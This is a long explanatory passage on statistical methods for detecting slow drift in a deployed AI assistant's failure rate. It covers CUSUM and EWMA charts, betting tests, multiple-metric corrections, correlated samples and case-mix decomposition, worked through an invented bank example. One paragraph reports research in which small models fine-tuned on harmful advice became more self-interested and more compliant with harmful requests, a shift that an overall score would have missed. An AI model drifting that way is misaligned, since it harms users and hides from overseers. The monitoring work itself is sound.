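The simplest way to combine the weeks is to add them. The total is 396 failures against an expected 320, and the standard deviation of a sixteen-week total is 17.7. The excess is 4.3 standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such periods.

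A plain total works badly when a system behaves well for a long time before it starts to drift. If the same sixteen weeks followed two years of exactly 20 failures a week, the grand total would be only 1.6 standard deviations too high. The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the week's count and k is a reference value somewhat above the baseline. A count above k raises the sum S by the difference, and a count below k lowers it by the difference. S never falls below zero, so good weeks cannot offset later bad ones. The operator raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

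With k = 24 and h = 13, the sum stays at zero for seven weeks. Week 8 adds 2, and the sum reaches 11 in week 12. Week 13 adds 3 more, which brings it to 14 and triggers the alarm. No count so far has exceeded 29.

The sum also gives a rough estimate of the current rate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, divides the sum by the number of weeks since it was last zero and adds the reference value, which here gives 14/6 + 24, or 26.3 failures a week. The sum first left zero in week 8, when the counts passed the reference value, but a slow drift would have begun earlier.

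The choice of k determines which changes the CUSUM detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k halfway between the baseline and the level the operator wants to detect, so a k of 24 suits a jump from 20 to 28 failures a week. For that jump, it gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same frequency of false alarms. But a drifting failure rate rises through every level in between, so no single k is best throughout, and the operator has to decide which rate is most important to detect.

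*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared the two charts on real escalator maintenance data, tracking the time between faults and the time needed for repairs, both of which had become shorter. The CUSUM passed 5.5 by the sixteenth observation, enough to trigger an alarm even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart gave no alarm, even when set to allow one false alarm in 50.

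### Weighted averages and trend lines

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent weeks more weight without discarding older ones:

z_t = λ · x_t + (1 − λ) · z_(t−1)

It starts at the baseline, and λ is the weight of the newest count. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a λ near 1 makes the chart behave like Shewhart's, and a λ near 0 makes it behave like a CUSUM. After the first few weeks, the upper limit settles at

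n · p₀ + L · σ · √(λ / (2 − λ))

where σ is the standard deviation of a weekly count and L sets the width of the limits. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 24.3. The average passes it in week 12, one week before the CUSUM, but a difference of one week on one series means little. ISO's *Control charts* standard considers the EWMA especially worthwhile where testing is expensive or safety is at risk, which describes many reviews of AI decisions.

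The textbook chapter compares the three charts by their average run length, meaning the average number of observations before an alarm. The figures below are for single measurements with a bell-shaped distribution and a sudden, lasting shift:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms only) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
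| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A shift of half a standard deviation would raise the bank's failure rate from 2.0 to about 2.2 per cent. If the bank's counts followed the same pattern, Shewhart's chart would take about three years to detect this rise, and the other two about nine months. Shewhart's chart detects large shifts faster than the other two, so the textbook chapter suggests running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side.

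A trend test asks whether later weeks have more failures than earlier ones. A common version is

z = Σ (t − t̄) · x_t / √(n · p̄ · (1 − p̄) · Σ (t − t̄)²)

where t̄ is the middle of the period (8.5) and p̄ is the failure rate over the whole period (2.475 per cent). Weeks after the middle count positively and weeks before it count negatively. The result is 250 / 90.6, or 2.8 standard deviations. The fitted line rises by about 0.7 failures a week.

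This evidence is weaker than the 4.3 from the total, because the test does not measure how far the whole series lies above 20. For the same reason, it can be run without a baseline. If the rate had jumped to 2.5 per cent before week 1 and stayed there, the trend would be zero and this test would miss the change, although the other methods would detect it.

### How well anyone knows the baseline

The excess is 4.3 standard deviations only if the baseline is exactly 2 per cent, and in practice the bank has to estimate the baseline. If it checked 4,000 messages before week 1 and found 80 failures, the true baseline could easily be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. Allowing for this uncertainty reduces the excess to 1.8 standard deviations, which is less than the trend test gave without using a baseline. With 50,000 earlier messages and 1,000 failures, the excess would be 3.6 standard deviations.

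Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) explain in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* why no method can avoid this problem. To recognise a change, an observer needs enough earlier data to estimate the old level accurately relative to the size of the change. If the change comes right after the first observation, the data look the same as if nothing had changed. For slow drift, the most useful labels may therefore be the ones an operator collects at launch, when nothing seems to be wrong.

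An uncertain baseline also produces false alarms, because limits that are too narrow are crossed too often. One remedy is to widen the limits. In one of the textbook chapter's examples, with a baseline of 100 observations, the EWMA's multiplier L must rise from 2.938 to 3.384 to guarantee, with 90 per cent confidence, that false alarms are no more frequent than intended.

Wheeler (2022) makes the more basic objection, in the magazine *Quality Digest*, that a CUSUM assumes a process was predictable to begin with, when control charts were meant to be used to test that. He is right about the assumption, but an operator can test it. The bank could first plot its launch period on a Shewhart chart, and start the CUSUM only if the early counts look like chance variation around a steady level.

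### Why the baseline must not follow the data

Many monitoring dashboards compare the latest week with the recent past. In week 16, the bank has 31 failures against an average of 28.5 over the previous four weeks. The gap of 2.5 is less than half a standard deviation, so the week looks ordinary. The other weeks from week 5 onwards look ordinary too, because no count exceeds the average of the previous four by more than 3.5.

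Waiting longer does not make slow drift easier to detect against a rolling baseline. The mean of the previous four weeks describes the level two and a half weeks ago. If the weekly number of failures rises by 0.7 each week, the expected gap between the current week and the baseline is about 1.8 failures, whether the failure rate has reached 3 per cent or 10. The gap depends on how fast the rate is rising, so it stays small when drift is slow.

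Alarm thresholds that update automatically can have the same problem. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an AI-controlled robot is about to fail at a task. In one set of simulated tasks, a version that updated its threshold after every attempt flagged only 29 per cent of the failing attempts, compared with 94 per cent for a version that updated it only after successful attempts. The first version also had a lower false-alarm rate, 0.5 per cent against 8.2 per cent, so an operator who looked only at false alarms might have preferred it.

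*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies a CUSUM to groups of AI agents and continually adjusts the threshold so that alarms occur at a chosen rate. Its proof about false alarms covers the case where no drift has occurred. If the adjustment continued during a drift, the threshold could rise along with the data until alarms were as rare as before. An operator using this kind of scheme should freeze the threshold once it settles.

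Still, no baseline should last forever. The bank could reasonably reset its own in three situations:

- It has deliberately changed what the assistant does, and someone has compared the new failure rate with an outside standard and accepted it.
- It has changed the definition of failure and relabelled the old sample.
- It has found that the original baseline was wrong, for example because the launch period included a two-week fault.

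A repair doesn't belong on this list, because it is meant to return the system to the old baseline. The running sum should restart after the repair, but the baseline should stay the same. Restarting the sum at half the threshold gives a faster warning if the repair has failed. In the textbook chapter's figures, this shortens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, with only slightly more frequent false alarms.

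*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a CUSUM to detect when an image classifier's stated probabilities no longer match what happens. One remedy it suggests is to recalibrate the classifier on recent data. This changes the forecasts without relaxing the standard, since a forecast of 70 per cent should still come true 70 per cent of the time. A failure rate has no such built-in target, so recent data cannot show what level is acceptable.

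Resetting the baseline on a schedule can hide a slow rise, as a rolling baseline does. If the bank moved its baseline to the current level every eight weeks and set k four failures above it, a rise of 0.7 a week would add only 3 or 4 to the sum before the next reset, well below the threshold of 13. Even when a reset is justified, a second chart against the launch baseline is worth keeping, because several small changes that each seemed acceptable can add up to a large one.

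### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold detects real drift sooner but raises more false alarms. The table gives approximate figures for the bank's CUSUM with the reference value fixed at 24.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a jump to 2.8% | Alarm in the invented series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 weeks | 2 weeks | Week 11 |
| 9 | 3 years | 3 weeks | Week 12 |
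| 13 | 13 years | 4 weeks | Week 13 |
| 20 | Over 150 years | 6 weeks | Week 15 |

Delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. For a single chart, a fairly high threshold therefore prevents many false alarms with little extra delay. Raising it from 5 to 13 adds about two weeks of delay and turns an alarm that staff would soon learn to ignore into one that should make them stop work and investigate. The best setting depends on how much harm a false alarm and a late alarm would each do. Two more weeks at a failure rate of 2.8 per cent would mean about 640 additional failed messages, which may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy replies but not if they are payments to the wrong account.

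Tests on medical models show a similar pattern. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking whether clinical risk models treat patient groups fairly, tested several CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs each, with an artificial shift halfway through every run. The lowest threshold detected 41 of the shifts and raised 59 false alarms. Doubling it reduced detections to 38 and false alarms to 11, but increased the average delay among detected shifts from about 1.5 to 2.9 time windows. Those shifts began at a fixed moment, so the delays are probably a poor guide to how long it takes to detect slow drift.

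The size of the change affects the detection delay even more than the threshold does. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect when a provider of open-weight language models becomes less accurate than it was when it passed an initial test. The expected delay there grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the fall in accuracy, so a fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

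The hypothetical insurer has far less data than the bank. Its monthly sample of 300 refusals should contain 30 wrong ones in January and 45 in December. The three-sigma limit on Shewhart's chart is 45.6, so the chart might well raise no alarm all year. A CUSUM with a reference value of 33 and a threshold of 16 would raise a false alarm less than once in ten years. If the counts rose as expected, it would detect the drift in August. By then, the insurer would have wrongly refused about 130 more households than it would have at January's rate. To detect the drift much earlier, the insurer would have to reinvestigate more claims or accept more false alarms.

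### When failures are rare

Some failures are serious enough to matter at rates far below 2 per cent. Suppose the bank's assistant occasionally reveals one customer's details to another, but staff check 3,000 messages and find no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n · p is about 3. So when no failures are found in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Here that is 1 in 1,000, or as many as 40 leaks in the week's 40,000 messages.

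Detecting a change in such a rate takes a lot of data. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and the bank wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. It needs about 9,000 labelled messages if it knows the old rate exactly, or about 19,000 from each period if it has to estimate both rates. Detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per cent takes only about 450 messages if the old rate is known. At 1,000 labels a week, the bank would need about nine weeks to notice that the leak rate had doubled if it knew the old rate, and about 19 weeks to establish a baseline if it didn't.

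Weekly counts of zero, one and two also make a poor control chart. The bank can instead record the number of decisions between one failure and the next, as the escalator study did with the time between faults. This uses each failure as soon as it occurs, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures the bank needs to see. The bank could learn faster from a more common precursor, such as the assistant opening the wrong customer's file without revealing anything. But precursors and leaks may not rise together. A change that made the assistant more talkative could increase leaks while the number of wrongly opened files stayed the same.

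### What a quiet chart rules out

Suppose instead that the bank's CUSUM had stayed below 13 for all sixteen weeks. That would almost rule out a steady failure rate of 2.8 per cent, since at that rate the sum would stay below 13 in fewer than 1 in 100 sixteen-week runs. It would be only weak evidence against a rate of 2.2 per cent, at which the first alarm takes well over a year on average. That lower rate would still mean 80 extra failures a week, or about 4,000 a year.

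Some methods set the size of a tolerable change in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a method that raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the current failure rate exceeds the upper confidence bound on the baseline rate plus a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent should not trigger an alarm, however long it lasts. The version for drifting data tests the average failure rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few failures can delay the alarm, as it did with the plain total.

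When the bank reports that there was no alarm, it should therefore also report what failure rate would almost certainly have caused one. "No alarm in sixteen weeks" could mean that nothing changed or that nobody labelled enough messages to see a change. If the bank adds that a steady rate of 2.8 per cent would almost certainly have caused an alarm in that time, a reader can judge whether the check was sensitive enough.

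## False alarms from repeated checks and many metrics

Suppose the bank runs a separate significance test on each week's 1,000 messages, at the usual 5 per cent level, instead of using control charts. Even if its assistant never changes, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. If the bank tests 20 metrics this way, it should expect 20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52 false alarms a year, an average of one a week, and staff would soon stop reading them.

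### Testing the same data again

Many dashboards add each week's labels to a growing total and retest the total. These tests share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with fresh data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how slowly, for equal batches of bell-shaped data and a 5 per cent test:

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, fresh data each time | Chance of a false alarm, one growing dataset |
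|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

The last column keeps rising with the number of tests, so an analyst who retests the total every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually report drift in a system that has none.

A crude remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among all the planned tests. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that versions of this made the test much less sensitive, because they ignore the overlap between one test and the next.

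### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A better remedy treats the test as a series of bets. The bank starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on every message that staff check. A failure multiplies its money by 1.25, and a good reply multiplies it by about 0.995. Each multiplier is the probability of that result if the failure rate is 2.5 per cent, divided by its probability at the baseline rate of 2 per cent. This gives 2.5/2 for a failure and 97.5/98 for a good reply.

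If the rate is still 2 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × (0.975 / 0.98) = 1

The game is then fair, so the bank can't expect to profit. If the rate has risen well above 2 per cent, the bank's money tends to grow. If the bank starts with £1, the amount it holds at any moment is an e-value, which measures the evidence against "nothing has changed".

A bettor who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Bettors who plan to stop at £20 end with £1 on average, and if more than 1 in 20 of them reached £20, their winnings alone would push the average above £1. So if the bank raises an alarm at £20, its risk of ever raising a false one is at most 5 per cent, however often it checks.

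In the sixteen weeks of invented data from the previous section, the bank's money falls to 13p by week 5, because the early counts are close to the baseline. It recovers to about £13 in week 12 and reaches £36 in week 13, which triggers the alarm. By week 16 it exceeds £5,000.

If the bank had bet on a failure rate of 3 per cent, it would have lost so much in the early weeks that it would have had only £1.69 at the end. But it can hedge by putting 50p on each bet. The combined money then passes £20 in week 14, only one week later than if the bank had known the right bet.

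A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible failure rate. The analyst runs a separate game against each rate and discards the rate if its game reaches £20. The remaining rates form an interval, which the analyst updates as labels arrive. The game against the true rate is fair, so there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has this guarantee only if the analyst checks once, at a time fixed in advance.

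### Allowing for a tolerated harm

The game above assumes that the bank knows its baseline exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which alarms only when a rise exceeds a chosen tolerance, allows for uncertainty on both sides:

1. The operator chooses the tolerance and an acceptable risk of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5 per cent. Half of this risk goes to errors about the baseline and half to errors about current performance.
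2. From a fixed sample of labelled decisions, the operator calculates an upper bound on the baseline failure rate. An ordinary bound is enough, because this calculation happens only once.
3. As new labels arrive, the operator updates a lower bound on the current failure rate. This bound has to come from a confidence sequence, because the operator will look at it many times.
4. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

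Labels can arrive late or in batches. The measure of harm must have a known maximum, as a failure label of 0 or 1 does. This rules out financial losses with no upper limit.

If the bank has 80 failures in 4,000 launch messages, the upper bound on its launch failure rate is just under 2.5 per cent. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound reaches about 3 per cent. The average over the sixteen weeks is 2.475 per cent, so the version for drifting data would give no alarm, even though the bank's current failure rate is about 3 per cent.

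Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. They ran their test 50 times for each distortion, with a tolerance of 10 per cent. The network's performance did not appear to decline on clean images. Among the distortions, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although people would probably find the shifted digits the easiest to read. In a similar test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. The visible size of a change was a poor guide to the damage, which supports measuring failures directly.

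However, both experiments used sudden changes. The evidence on gradual drift comes from simulated data, in which the share of one class rose from 25 to 85 per cent in ten-point steps. The method consistently detected the resulting harm, but that drift was far larger than the bank's.

### Comparing the past with the present

The bank could keep a good first year from delaying the alarm by starting a new test at every point in time and responding when any of them raises an alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas achieve something similar with two confidence sequences, one running forward from the first observation and the other running backward from the latest. If the true rate hasn't changed, both should contain it, so the method raises an alarm when they no longer overlap.

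This method needs no separate baseline sample and no guess about the new failure rate, but it does not guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. If each sequence has an error risk of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) observations. With α = 0.001, that minimum is 500 observations, which is nearly ten years if the bank treats each weekly count as one observation, but only half a week if it treats each labelled message as one.

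Shekhar and Ramdas also analyse a simpler detector that uses only the forward sequence and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α. When the change comes late, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change, so quadrupling that time about doubles the delay. Their analysis assumes one abrupt change between two stable levels. If the failure rate rises gradually instead, the limit on false alarms still holds, because it concerns a system that has not changed, but the results on delay no longer apply directly.

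*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, that many tests react to harmless changes. It builds on an existing method called a conformal test martingale, which scores how badly a model's prediction misses each outcome, ranks the score among earlier ones, and bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the bet is fair. But a harmless change in the cases can also make the ranks uneven.

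WATCH adds another bet that uses only the inputs. When this bet detects a change in the kinds of cases, the main bet gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and wins only if the outcomes are still surprising. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that can represent predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. When the patients became somewhat younger, the system adapted and raised no alarm. It raised an alarm when they became much older than those in the training data. It also raised one when the relation between age and sepsis changed, as it might if a new microbe was especially severe in children. In that case the bet on inputs detected no change, which helped identify the cause. On real datasets, Prinster and colleagues report better performance than the leading alternatives.

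Researchers partly disagree about whether such bets suit slow drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the older, unweighted kind and found that it consistently detected only sharp changes. It gave similar results for slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift, and its winnings could fall again as the changed data became the norm. Prinster and colleagues reply that methods that track failures directly tend to detect harm more slowly. For slow drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's criticism seems more important, because the earlier cases used for comparison include some that have already drifted. Comparing each new case with a fixed early sample, which WATCH's description allows for, should reduce this problem.

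### The price of looking whenever you like

Shekhar and Ramdas give a formula for a confidence sequence for normally distributed measurements with a known variance. After 1,000 measurements, its interval is about 2.1 times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes more than four times as much data.

In the bank's case, a single test of the accumulated total, planned from the start for week 10, would have detected the rise three weeks before the bet reached £20. But the same test planned for week 9 would have missed it, and the bank could not have known which week to choose.

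The betting test takes longer to detect drift if the system has behaved well for a long time beforehand. After a year at exactly 20 failures a week, the original bet would have reduced the bank's £1 to less than a billionth of a penny. If the failure rate then jumped to 2.8 per cent, the bet would need about 25 weeks to reach £20. A CUSUM with a threshold of 13 would need about four weeks, because it never falls below zero. A more cautious betting scheme would lose less during the good year, but any test that limits the risk of a false alarm over an unlimited future has to require stronger evidence as time passes.

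For routine monitoring, the bank is therefore better off with the CUSUM. A false alarm about once in 13 years is tolerable if it takes staff a few days to investigate. The stricter guarantee is worth its drawbacks when a false alarm would do lasting damage, for example because an alarm automatically withdraws the assistant from service. It also suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new model version is worse than the old one, when managers want to watch results arrive and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

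### Many metrics and small groups

The bank can use the same kind of bet for several metrics. If it runs 20 bets, one per metric, and raises an alarm only when a bet reaches £400 instead of £20, the risk that at least one unchanged metric ever causes a false alarm is at most 20 × 1/400, or 5 per cent. In the invented series, the bet on the failure rate would reach £400 in week 15, so the alarm would come two weeks later than with the £20 threshold.

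This approach, known as the Bonferroni correction, protects against even one false alarm. An operator that can afford to investigate a few may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard procedure in 1995. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. With m metrics and a target rate of q, the analyst finds the last p-value in the ranking that satisfies

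p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / m

and flags that metric and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0025 and flags one metric. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with a 5 per cent target flags four, because 0.009 is below 4 × 0.05/20 = 0.01.

The procedure needs metrics that are independent or positively related in certain ways, and its guarantee covers only one round of testing. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so if the bank runs a new round each week, it still has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year.

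A single overall score would avoid the problem of many metrics, but it can hide drift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on harmful advice. This made them more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but an overall score across all the test questions would have missed the change.

Correcting too strictly for multiple tests can hide harm in the same way. Suppose the bank tracks 20 groups of customers, and one small group, such as people who use screen readers, contributes 500 labelled messages a quarter. If this group's failure rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, a single test at the 5 per cent level has about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the change. A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups lowers that chance to about 44 per cent. A large group with the same doubling would still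 almost certainly trigger an alarm, so the correction is most likely to hide harm in groups with little data.

The bank could label more of the small group's messages, or give a larger share of the 5 per cent to groups for whom a failure would be worse. It could also use a lenient threshold to decide what to investigate and a strict one to decide what to report as drift. If an investigation takes a day and a missed problem leaves screen-reader users without access to their accounts, it is reasonable to accept several false alarms to find one real problem.

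### Decisions that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that one failure does not make another more likely. But a customer who confuses the assistant once will probably confuse it again. If a sample contains m decisions from each user, and the correlation between two decisions for the same user is ρ, the variance of the failure rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

If 100 users each contribute 10 decisions, and decisions from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be if all the decisions were independent. The 1,000 decisions therefore contain about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the standard error (the typical size of chance error in the estimated rate) should be 38 per cent larger than if they were independent.

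If the bank's sample had this structure, its total excess over sixteen weeks would fall from 4.3 standard deviations to 3.1. The effect on its CUSUM would be greater, and the bank should expect a false alarm every year or two instead of one in about 13 years. The betting game would also no longer be fair, because after one failure the next message from the same customer has more than a 2 per cent chance of failing.

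How much this matters depends on how the bank draws its sample. If staff choose 100 customers and read ten messages from each, the factor of 1.9 applies. If they draw 1,000 messages at random from 40,000, and customers send about ten messages each, about four in five of the sampled messages will be the only one sampled from that customer, and the variance grows by only about 2 per cent. Random sampling does not remove correlation from a shared cause, such as an outage that affects everyone on the same day.

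When an analyst can't avoid using related decisions, they can treat each group of related decisions as one unit. Kaplan asked the models six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, for 180 prompts in total. To estimate the uncertainty, he repeatedly resampled whole questions, keeping the six answers to each question together. The bank could resample customers in the same way, keeping each customer's decisions together.

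Kaplan also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small; one that is 50 per cent too small needs doubling. The range comes from an earlier version of Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which compared ordinary standard errors with corrected ones in a few demonstrations and did not survey published evaluations. The latest version gives 53 to 70 per cent for its applications to safety and political ideology.

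The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions are a separate source of error from the correlation between one customer's messages. Ordinary standard errors allow for the choice of test cases but ignore both. In the safety demonstration, three language models judged 141 responses, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the overall result. More test cases cannot remove this error. In a test on comparisons between chatbots, 95 per cent intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, the intervals had narrowed around that judge's view and contained the target value less than 80 per cent of the time.

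Messing's figures matter more for estimating the true failure rate than for detecting a change in it. If the bank keeps the same judge and instructions, much of the judge's bias appears in both periods and cancels out. Kaplan makes the same argument, except for changes that the judge cannot detect at all. The bank should therefore not double every limit on its control chart, but it needs the larger standard error when it compares periods with different judges.

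### Seasons

A failure rate can rise every winter and fall every spring. Suppose the bank's assistant normally fails on 20 of every 1,000 messages, but on 28 of every 1,000 during the six weeks around the new year, when customers ask about unfamiliar charges and tax forms. A CUSUM with a reference value of 24 would gain four points a week during that period and pass the alarm threshold of 13 in the fourth week, so it would raise the same alarm every year.

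The bank can vary the reference value by season, using 32 in those six weeks and 24 otherwise, but it has to estimate the seasonal pattern from earlier winters. An estimate from one winter is typically off by about two failures a week, which is half the margin between the expected count and the reference value. A second winter of data reduces the error, provided that the assistant had not already begun to drift by then.

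In its first year, the bank has no earlier winter for comparison, so steady drift from a spring launch to January can look the same in the logs as a winter peak. If the bank treats drift as seasonal and builds the rise into the reference value, it hides the drift. It should be able to distinguish the two in spring, because only a seasonal rise should disappear by then. In the meantime, it can reinvestigate some of the failures or run January's messages through the previous summer's version of the system, if it kept a copy.

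### Metrics chosen after seeing the data

An analyst who explores a log will usually find something that got worse. With 20 independent metrics and no real change, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change at the 5 per cent level. If the report mentions only that metric, readers can't tell that it was the worst of 20.

The choice of judge gives the analyst similar freedom. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who re-evaluated studies that used language models to label text. Changes to the model, the prompt and other settings led to wrong conclusions for 31 per cent of the hypotheses. Someone who chose the settings deliberately could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects. Either an operator that wants to reassure its customers or a critic who wants to alarm them could misuse this freedom.

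Exploration is still necessary, because nobody can predict every kind of failure. The solution is to confirm a discovery with data that played no part in it. Kaplan first tested seven aspects of behaviour and found the clearest shifts in two of them. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

The bank could set aside a random half of its log before anyone explores the rest. Both halves cover the same months, so a drift that appears in one should appear in the other. The bank should assign whole customers, rather than single messages, to each half. Otherwise, one customer's repeated failures could suggest a new metric in the first half and then appear to confirm it in the second.

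## Changes in users and cases that imitate or hide drift

The bank's failure rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent over sixteen weeks, which is more than chance would explain. The customers may have changed, and the assistant may still be answering exactly as it did at launch. Suppose that 90 per cent of messages at launch are easy, such as questions about a balance, and the assistant fails on 1 per cent of them. The rest are hard, such as disputed payments, and it fails on 11 per cent of those. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2.0 per cent. If a wave of card fraud doubles the share of hard messages to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises to 3.0 per cent, although the assistant fails no more often on either kind. A CUSUM would raise an alarm, as it would for real drift.

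| Situation | Share of hard messages | Failure rate, easy | Failure rate, hard | Failure rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 1.0% | 11% | 2.0% |
| More hard messages | 20% | 1.0% | 11% | 3.0% |
| Hidden drift | 2% | 1.8% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Hidden improvement | 20% | 0.9% | 10% | 2.7% |

A change in the mix of messages can also hide drift. In the third row, the assistant has become worse at both kinds of message, but hard ones are now so rare that the total hasn't moved. If their share had fallen to 1 per cent, the total would have dropped to 1.9 per cent. In the last row, the assistant has improved on both kinds, but the total has risen. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a total moves in the opposite direction from every group within it.

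### Separating the mix from the rates

The bank can chart each group separately, or it can standardise, which means applying the current failure rates to a fixed case mix, usually the one at launch:

standardised rate = Σ P₀(x) · e₁(x)

Here P₀ is the share of each kind of message at launch and e₁ is that kind's failure rate now. When only the number of hard messages has grown, the standardised rate stays at 2.0 per cent. With hidden drift, the rate is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.8 per cent, so the drift becomes visible.

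Standardising makes the estimate noisier. If hard messages are only 2 per cent of the total, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20, and those 20 carry a tenth of the weight in the standardised rate. The standard error of that rate for one week is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary rate. The bank can reduce this error by sampling hard messages more heavily.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the change in a total into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates:

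F₁ − F₀ = Σ (P₁ − P₀) · (e₀ + e₁)/2 + Σ (e₁ − e₀) · (P₀ + P₁)/2

The first sum multiplies each change in share by the average of the old and new failure rates. The second multiplies each change in failure rate by the average of the old and new shares. For hidden drift, the first sum is 0.08 × 1.4 − 0.08 × 11.5 = −0.81, and the second is 0.8 × 0.94 + 1 × 0.06 = +0.81.

| Situation | Change in total (percentage points) | Due to mix | Due to rates |
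|---|---|---|---|
| More hard messages | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hidden drift | 0.00 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| Hidden improvement | +0.72 | +0.96 | −0.24 |

The averages matter when mix and rates worsen together. Suppose the share of hard messages doubles to 20 per cent while their failure rate rises from 11 to 16 per cent, so the overall failure rate rises from 2.0 to 4.0 per cent. If the analyst changes the mix first and then the rates, each accounts for one percentage point of the increase. If she changes the rates first, the rates account for only half a point. Kitagawa's formula assigns the rates the midpoint, 0.75 points. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) extends this averaging to many simultaneous changes with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

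Economists use a related regression method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which can handle characteristics such as age without dividing them into groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods overlap only in special circumstances. The bank's example is one of these, because each message belongs to exactly one group and either fails or does not.

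Neither method can adjust for differences that nobody recorded. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the Oaxaca–Blinder method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, includes the effect of unobserved factors in the part of each gap that recorded characteristics don't explain. For the bank, that is the part due to rates. Suppose half of the hard messages concern card disputes, which fail 5 per cent of the time, and half concern the accounts of customers who have died, which fail 17 per cent of the time. If the second kind grows to three-quarters, the failure rate for hard messages rises from 11 to 14 per cent. An analyst who records only "easy" and "hard" would report drift, even though neither kind of hard message fails more often than before.

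Finer groups help as long as the assistant's behaviour doesn't affect which group a message falls into. The bank should group messages by what the customer first asked. If it grouped them by length of conversation, a worsening assistant would produce more long conversations, and the adjustment would wrongly attribute part of the decline to a change in the mix.

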